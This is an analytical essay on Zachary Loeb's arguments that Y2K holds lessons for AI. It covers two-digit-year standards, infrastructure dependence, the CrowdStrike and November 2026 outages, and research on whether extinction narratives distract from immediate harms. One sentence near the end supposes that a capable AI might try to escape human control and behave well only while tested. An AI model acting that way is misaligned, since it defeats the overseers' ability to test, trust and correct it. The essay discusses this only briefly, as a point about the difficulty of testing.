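Loeb's request would be stronger if he named a conclusion in the book that Mumford's work would have led Marx to revise. He suggests only that earlier critics could have raised broader questions about ideology. He is also quick to accept Marx's account of self-driving cars, which he summarises as grand promises followed by a quiet retreat. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. They may still add to traffic, as Uber did, but engineers have got further than Loeb or Marx expected.

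### Pessimism and the benefits of technology

Loeb argues that a warning isn't a prediction. This is his answer to the label "prophet of doom", which reviewers gave Mumford and a reader could also give Loeb. Mumford compared himself to the prophet Jonah, who told people that things would get worse unless they changed their behaviour. He said he would die happy if his tombstone could read that he was "an absolute fool" and that none of the disasters he predicted had come to pass. In his NPR interview about Y2K, Loeb quoted Mumford's remark that he was a pessimist about probabilities and an optimist about possibilities, meaning that he thought things would probably go badly but still believed people could do better.

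This is a fair answer to the charge of fatalism, but it also makes the warnings hard to test, because a disaster would confirm them and the absence of one could mean that people listened. The quiet New Year of 2000 likewise couldn't show whether the Y2K repairs had been necessary. Loeb concedes that how readers judge Mumford will probably depend on whether they share his outlook.

Some of Mumford's claims were specific enough to check, and his record is mixed. He wrote in 1970 that no action or conversation would escape surveillance by computer. That was remarkable foresight, and Loeb reasonably connects it with Google, Facebook and the National Security Agency. But Mumford also expected this surveillance to mean the "total destruction of autonomy", which hasn't happened. He thought computers could follow programs but never invent new ones, but AI systems now write programs.

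A more serious objection is that Mumford and Loeb undercount what technology has done for people. Washing machines have saved people a lot of hard work, and vaccines have saved many lives. The word "bribe" makes it hard to credit technology for this, because the more a machine helps people, the better it works as a bribe. In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher gives a modest defence of the view that technology plays a key role in making things turn out well, and he distinguishes weak and strong forms of it. Mumford and Loeb mostly attack a strong form, the belief that machines will solve "every human problem". You can reject that strong form and still think technology has done much more good than harm.

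Loeb replies in his Real Life essay that the benefits are genuine, and that Mumford himself rode in cars, took planes and talked to friends on the telephone. Mumford advised looking at the losses along with the gains before accepting a new technology, and asking whether the gains would last. Weizenbaum made a related point in 1976, after hearing the historian Melvin Kranzberg attack Mumford at a conference. He complained that Kranzberg credited technology with everything good that came of it and blamed human weakness for everything bad.

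Weizenbaum was right that this is bad accounting, but Loeb's is not much better. He lists surveillance, environmental destruction, the exploitation of workers and the concentration of wealth, and he grants that people get impressive devices. He doesn't try to work out whether the harms or the benefits are greater, or for whom. His research on Y2K contains some of the evidence he would need, since Americans paid heavily to keep their computers working. They spent some of that money because they were trapped, as the idea of blackmail would suggest, but surely much of it because the computers were useful.

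## What Loeb says Y2K can teach about AI

Loeb applies his history of Y2K to AI in *New Initials, Old Issues*, which the Social Science Research Council published on 6 May 2026. He begins with three futures that people fear: AI wipes out humanity, AI makes inescapable surveillance possible, or layoffs and machine-made content leave people feeling that life has no meaning. Loeb understands why people dwell on these futures, since technology executives and financiers talk about them so often. But he asks whether they distract us from duller dangers that are still serious.

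Loeb has in mind two dangers that Y2K also involved. Engineers may be adopting technical standards today that look harmless but will cause trouble in thirty years. AI may also become part of infrastructure that everyone relies on, including people who refuse to use it.

### How two-digit years became standard

Programmers dropped the century from dates to save memory, and standards bodies then adopted the practice. In November 1968 the US National Bureau of Standards issued FIPS PUB 4, a federal standard for dates in data exchanged between computers, which specified two digits each for the month, day and year. The American National Standards Institute's ANSI X3.30-1971 also allowed a shortened year where the century was obvious.

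The federal standard let people write all four digits of the year when their data covered more than one century, and the ANSI standard allowed truncation only in certain circumstances. Loeb mentions these qualifications but gives them little weight, because the specification was still for six-digit dates.

In 1971 Robert Bemer commented on these standards in the *Honeywell Computer Journal*, in what Loeb calls the first published warning about Y2K. Bemer advised "extreme caution" with two-digit years. Loeb notes that "extreme" is the only word in the article that anyone could call hyperbolic. In 1979 Bemer was more explicit, writing that a program "may fail from ambiguity in the year 2000".

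The story is good evidence that a convention can outlast the reason for it, but weaker evidence that the standards caused Y2K. Before 1968, programmers were already leaving the century out of dates, and the standards covered data passing between computers, so a programmer could still use four digits inside a program. The standards probably made it harder for one organisation to change on its own, because its data had to match everyone else's.

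Loeb doesn't name an AI standard that might turn out the same way. One candidate is the Model Context Protocol, a set of rules for connecting AI models to other software. Anthropic published it in 2024, and its competitors soon adopted it. The first version had no common way to check who was connecting, and Anthropic added one within months. People are still revising the protocol while it is new and easy to change, whereas most of Bemer's readers waited a quarter of a century to act.

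### From computers to critical infrastructure

By the 1990s the government had begun to treat dependence on computers as a weakness. At the first House hearing on Y2K, in 1996, several witnesses called it an infrastructure issue that could affect water, gas, electricity, telephones and banks. That July President Clinton set up a commission on critical infrastructure, and its 1997 report used Y2K as a well-known example of the country's vulnerability. In May 1998 Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63), which warned that as the country's computer systems became "increasingly automated and interlinked", they created "new vulnerabilities".

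Loeb stresses that people depended on computers even if they rarely or never used one at home. A person who had never touched a keyboard still needed the power company's computers to work. He thinks companies are now putting AI into the same kinds of systems, again for efficiency and savings, in industries such as finance, telecommunications, and oil and gas. So people who refuse to use AI may still come to depend on it and on the choices of the people who build it.

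He writes that AI is becoming "intertwined" with these sectors, but he doesn't say which jobs it does in them. If a bank uses AI to draft letters and the AI fails, the staff can write the letters. But if a bank uses AI to approve payments and has let go of the people who used to do it, the payments stop. Only the second bank depends on AI the way power companies depended on computers in 1999. Loeb cites a source for only one of the three sectors, banking. He is probably right that they are coming to rely on AI more, since companies don't pay for AI to leave it unused, but he doesn't show how much they rely on it already.

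Loeb is careful about what the history can prove. He says Y2K can't show whether AI will end the world, and he raises the worry about distraction as a question. But by the end of the essay he advises readers to look at everyday uses of AI "instead of focusing on End of Days scenarios". That amounts to answering his own question without arguing for the answer.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Loeb (2024) had already used this reasoning in *Y2K Sent A Warning*, published in *Time*, without applying it to AI. He argued that the CrowdStrike outage showed how little people had learned from Y2K. He wrote that the computers we depend on are fragile and so much a part of daily life that a failure "can hit us everywhere at once".

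Loeb takes his evidence mostly from Congress. At the 1996 hearing, Kevin Schick, a research director at the consultancy Gartner, said "we use computers for everything". Senator Robert Bennett surveyed the ten largest electric, oil and gas utilities about their preparations, and their answers made him worry about power shortages. Other hearings covered nuclear reactors, oil imports and McDonald's readiness.

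Loeb also quotes Schick's remark that it costs far more to fix something after it breaks than before. Quiggin concluded the opposite about most Y2K repairs, and Schick's employer sold advice on the subject, but the remark fits the CrowdStrike outage well. Scientific American's *Massive CrowdStrike Tech Outage Highlights Global Vulnerabilities* explained that the company's faulty update reached computers automatically, but staff had to repair many of them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update had crashed 8.5 million machines, less than one per cent of all Windows computers. It still grounded flights because so many of those machines belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals.

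*cyberpandemic strikes a crowd*, from ISACA, an association of information security and audit professionals, objected that Y2K and the CrowdStrike outage were "quite different", because people knew about Y2K beforehand. Loeb grants that there were key differences but doesn't go through them. People had also predicted something like the CrowdStrike outage. According to Just Security's *our lives depend on cloud*, a study led by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warned in January 2024 that an ordinary technical or human error could set off a cascade of failures. But such a general warning is much less useful than Bemer's. Nobody could have used the study's warning to find and fix the faulty update in advance, although CrowdStrike could have tested the update better and sent it to a few customers first.

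### The outages of November 2026

Six months after Loeb's essay came out, a series of technology failures gave people another reason to think about dependence. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes them. On 11 November Microsoft's email and office software went down around the world. Two days later a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide halt in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had problems the next day.

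The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Their explanations were mostly mundane. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI was not responsible. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. Hanna and Muldowney write in *Why is Everything Breaking?* that officials eventually traced the flight stoppage to newly installed fibre-optic cable.

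AI's part in the failures was less direct. Security researchers had recently used AI to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations were rushing to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some of the NSA's systems did "not come back up" after this work. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) cites a newspaper report that experts blamed most of the failures on attempts to fix flaws that AI had found. Of the causes the Associated Press lists, only the NSA's clearly fits that explanation.

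Walker (2026) wrote in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that the outages probably weren't connected but that the vulnerabilities they revealed might be. This is close to Loeb's view, and the week's outages support what he says about computers. They don't show that anyone depends on AI, because none of them was caused by an AI system failing.

But the NSA's trouble points to a kind of dependence that Loeb leaves out. When somebody else's AI finds a flaw in a company's software, the company has to install a correction quickly, in case attackers exploit the flaw first, even if it has never used AI itself. The outages also give some support to Quiggin's view that computer systems were sturdier than the experts feared, because most services were back within hours and planes flew again the same day.

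### A fault, a date and a repair

Y2K was an unusually easy disaster to plan for because programmers knew what the fault was, when it would strike, and how to repair it. None of this is known about most of the risks that people worry about with AI.

The blogger Bryan makes much the same point in *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K* (2026). Everyone knew the Y2K problem would arrive on 1 January 2000, but nobody has a date for an AI catastrophe. Nobody wanted two-digit years to break banking software, whereas millions of people are deliberately trying to make AI more powerful. Programmers also knew how to fix Y2K, though the work was tedious and expensive, while nobody yet knows how to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend.

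AI's lack of a fixed deadline may be its most important difference from Y2K. Bemer correctly warned about Y2K in 1971, but most organisations ignored the warning until the deadline was a few years away. With AI there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that time is running out, so companies and governments that doubt the danger can always wait another year.

Some AI problems are more like Y2K. The PHP flaws were specific faults with specific corrections, and differed from Y2K only in that nobody knew when attackers would use them. The infrastructure risk that worries Loeb is also fairly manageable. A power company can list the places where it uses AI, switch the AI off in each one as a test, and check whether the power stays on. Testing whether a very capable AI system would try to escape human control would be much harder, since the system might behave well only because it was being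 tested.

Y2K is a better guide to AI's dull dangers than to its dramatic ones. This helps Loeb, who wants to discuss the dull ones, but it doesn't make them more important. Y2K was an infrastructure problem, so anyone who uses it to study AI will tend to find infrastructure problems.

Loeb says little about what to do. He ends with Bemer, who wrote in 1974 that "we are at the mercy of a system that must be fully operational", and who wondered whether the United States might one day need a Human Protection Agency. Loeb suggests the day may be coming soon but doesn't say what the agency would do. His research offers some ideas. Bennett's survey told Congress which utilities were behind, and Stephen Horn's grades embarrassed the slow federal agencies. Officials could ask the same utilities where they use AI and how long they could run without it.

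### Do extinction scenarios distract people?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction worry in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants answered questions about their concerns after reading news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

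The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction. This is the best evidence on the question, and it goes against the simple version of the worry, which is that people have a fixed amount of concern and direct all of it at catastrophe.

The experiments don't settle the matter for governments, though. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, notes that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Legislators have limited time for AI and have to choose what to discuss. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure harms that researchers have already documented.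 The experiments also don't quite test Loeb's version of the argument. Bias, for example, is an immediate harm that people already read about in the news, but Loeb is worried about technical standards and infrastructure, which few people were thinking about to begin with.

The history of Y2K also gives him a reason to doubt his suspicion. Frightening accounts of the problem, such as Peter de Jager's "Doomsday 2000", brought attention and money to some of the dullest work in computing. Programmers probably wouldn't have repaired more systems without such warnings.

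Loeb also wants readers to prefer sober, knowledgeable voices to hyperbolic ones. That was good advice in 1999, when the people who knew the most about the computers were mostly the least alarmed. It is harder to follow with AI. In *Fear Is Not an Argument*, the computer scientist Lemire (2026) calls the claim that AI might soon kill us all vague and unfalsifiable, but he acknowledges that Yoshua Bengio believes it. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who also warns of an existential threat, both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work that led to today's AI. Loeb mentions executives and financiers who talk about doom and may have something to sell, but not the scientists.

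### Y2K as a reason to relax, and as a reason to worry

Other people who compare AI with Y2K usually want to calm their readers. In *Do I Worry about AI?*, Noll (2026) lists "the Y2K crisis" with virtual reality and the metaverse among developments that were supposed to change everything, and says he worries more about people's habit of scaring themselves. *Hype about AI is overblown* (Palo Alto Daily Post, 2023) answers a claim that ChatGPT was bigger than Google by recalling the "hysteria" over the millennium bug.

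The conservative columnist David Strom goes further. In *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID Rolled Up* (2026), he says there is circumstantial evidence that someone planned the panic about AI and staged the incidents that set it off, though he admits he has no direct proof. In a second column published the same day, *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, he accepts that cyberattacks, economic harm and control of information are real dangers. All of these are opinion pieces, not evidence about how dangerous AI is.

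Loeb's history of Y2K undercuts the argument that people who fear AI now are probably wrong because people were also afraid in 1999 and nothing much happened. Repairs probably prevented serious harm then, so the quiet New Year is no reason to skip the work this time.

This only removes a bad reason for being calm about AI. Even if Y2K was as dangerous as Loeb thinks, fear of AI could still be mistaken, because the two dangers have almost nothing in common technically. His history is also a weaker argument against Willies, who accepts that the bug was real but complains about the spending. Quiggin's evidence supports that complaint, at least for small businesses and schools.

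In late 2023, *Wall Street Journal* columnist Peggy Noonan used the comparison with Y2K to raise the alarm about AI. Her column, *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, took up an acquaintance's idea that the century so far has been a "reverse Y2K". On this view, computers got through the date change, and the damage came slowly afterward, through algorithms that divided people and addicted children. Few people tried to stop it, because 2000 had turned out all right and they assumed this would too. Noonan thinks people are accepting AI just as passively, and she distrusts the people in Silicon Valley who are in charge of it.

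Loeb would have to reject Noonan's title, since on his account the first crisis was also real. Noonan partly agrees, writing that remedies "may have saved the day". But both worry about what people learned from the quiet New Year. Loeb wrote in *Time* that laughing at Y2K had kept people from planning better for the next failure, and Noonan thinks it left them off guard when social media came along. Neither offers much evidence. People had plenty of other reasons to join Facebook without thinking about the risks, and it seems unlikely that many were thinking about the millennium bug.
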